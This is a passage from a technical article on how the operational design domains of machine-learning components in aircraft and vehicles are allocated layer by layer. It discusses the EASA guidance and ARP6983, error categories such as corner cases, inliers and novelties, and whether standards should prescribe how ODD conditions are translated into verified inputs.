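Aviation engineers place an extra layer between the system and the data. In its first guidance on machine learning, from December 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used the concept of a machine-learning constituent, a group of hardware or software items that contains one or more trained models and the processing before and after them. The concept also appears in a process standard that SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing together. The draft was numbered AS6983 in February 2023 and later became ED-324/ARP6983. Both the standard and the EASA guidance have developed since then, so anyone citing them should check the current text.

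*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) explains how an aircraft's operational domain relates to the ODDs of its parts. The operational domain describes all the conditions the aircraft should be able to handle. Engineers allocate some or all of it to each subsystem, then to the machine-learning constituent and finally to the model, and each of these layers has its own ODD. A model's ODD can be smaller than the aircraft's domain if the full range is not feasible, or larger to leave a margin.

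One example is a constituent that works during take-off, at altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and speeds up to Mach 0.4. There are too few records of take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the model's ODD starts at 0 feet. The constituent must still handle a take-off from an airport at −500 feet, for example by switching to conventional software, and must keep that input from reaching the model.

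The same allocation would work for the speed-sign reader. The vehicle's ODD sets a minimum MOR of 200 metres. The constituent's ODD limits haze density to 0.527 and the distance to the sign to 50 metres. The model's ODD might add a minimum contrast between digits and background, and the constituent would reject any image below it. At each step the conditions get closer to pixel values, and an assessor can question one conversion at a time. Kaakai and colleagues list brightness, contrast and blur among the possible ODD parameters for optical sensors, so a constituent's ODD can include image properties.

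They also sort data by how it relates to an ODD. Three of their categories describe mistakes that a verified claim could hide:

- An infeasible corner case combines extreme values that can't occur together. A standing aircraft at 15,000 feet is one, since no runway is that high. A verifier that checks every combination of speed and altitude will include it and may return it as a counterexample.
- An inlier looks normal because of a processing error. If a scaling mistake turns a record from 20,000 feet into one from 2,000 feet, it passes every range check.
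- A novelty is inside the written ODD but would be outside if the ODD had one more parameter. In their example, the missing parameter is air temperature.

Novelties may be impossible to detect during operation, because engineers who could detect them would already have included the missing parameter in the ODD. Black ice causes the same difficulty for a camera if the ODD doesn't mention it.

The layers show where to do the translation but don't provide a method for it. Kaakai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that aviation standards had no rigorous process for developing and validating a constituent's ODD or for checking how well the data covers it. They planned to write one. They also warn against applying automotive guidance directly to aircraft, because aviation has different regulations and stricter assurance requirements.

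None of these documents gives a method for turning ODD conditions into a set of input arrays, so the developer has to choose the formula or generator. ISO/IEC requires engineers to define the domain, ISO requires them to refine it and justify the resulting safety requirements, and the aviation approach has them allocate it from layer to layer. Existing standards also use "domain" in many senses, including operational domain, data domain and validation domain, according to the proposal for ISO's *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems*. The proposal's target publication date was December 2026, but ISO still lists the project as newly registered.

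### Should a standard prescribe the translation?

The best argument for a prescribed method is that it would make claims comparable. Suppose two companies both claim that their sign readers work down to an MOR of 200 metres. One assumes that signs are 50 metres away and verifies haze densities up to 0.527, while the other assumes 25 metres and verifies only up to 0.312. Both proofs are correct, but the second is much easier to obtain. ISO/IEC accepts a comparison of two networks as accurate only if both were checked on the same domain, and developers who translate the same ODD differently are checking different domains. Developers also have an incentive to choose the smaller set, and the verifier can't detect this.

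A prescribed method would also help assessors, who could check a few numbers against a published formula instead of judging a new camera model for every project.

The argument against prescribing a method in a standard is that nobody has a good enough one for most attributes. No accepted formula exists for rain, let alone for pedestrians, and Ghalan and colleagues abandoned even the standard formula for fog. If a standard fixed one formula, developers could train their networks on exactly that formula and pass without improving performance in real fog. ISO avoids detailed requirements because the technology changes too quickly, and that reason applies here too.

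These objections are convincing for generators but much less so for the few attributes with a physical definition. A standard could require every fog claim to state the MOR, the distance, the haze colour and the formula. It could also provide a default formula, which developers may replace if they show that another fits their camera better. For generators, it could prescribe the test instead of the model, for example by setting a minimum number of new photographs from inside the ODD and a maximum distance between each photograph and the verified set. It could also require the list of what the proof leaves out, which takes the developer almost no effort to write. Such rules could go in the planned ISO series, in its later parts on machine learning.
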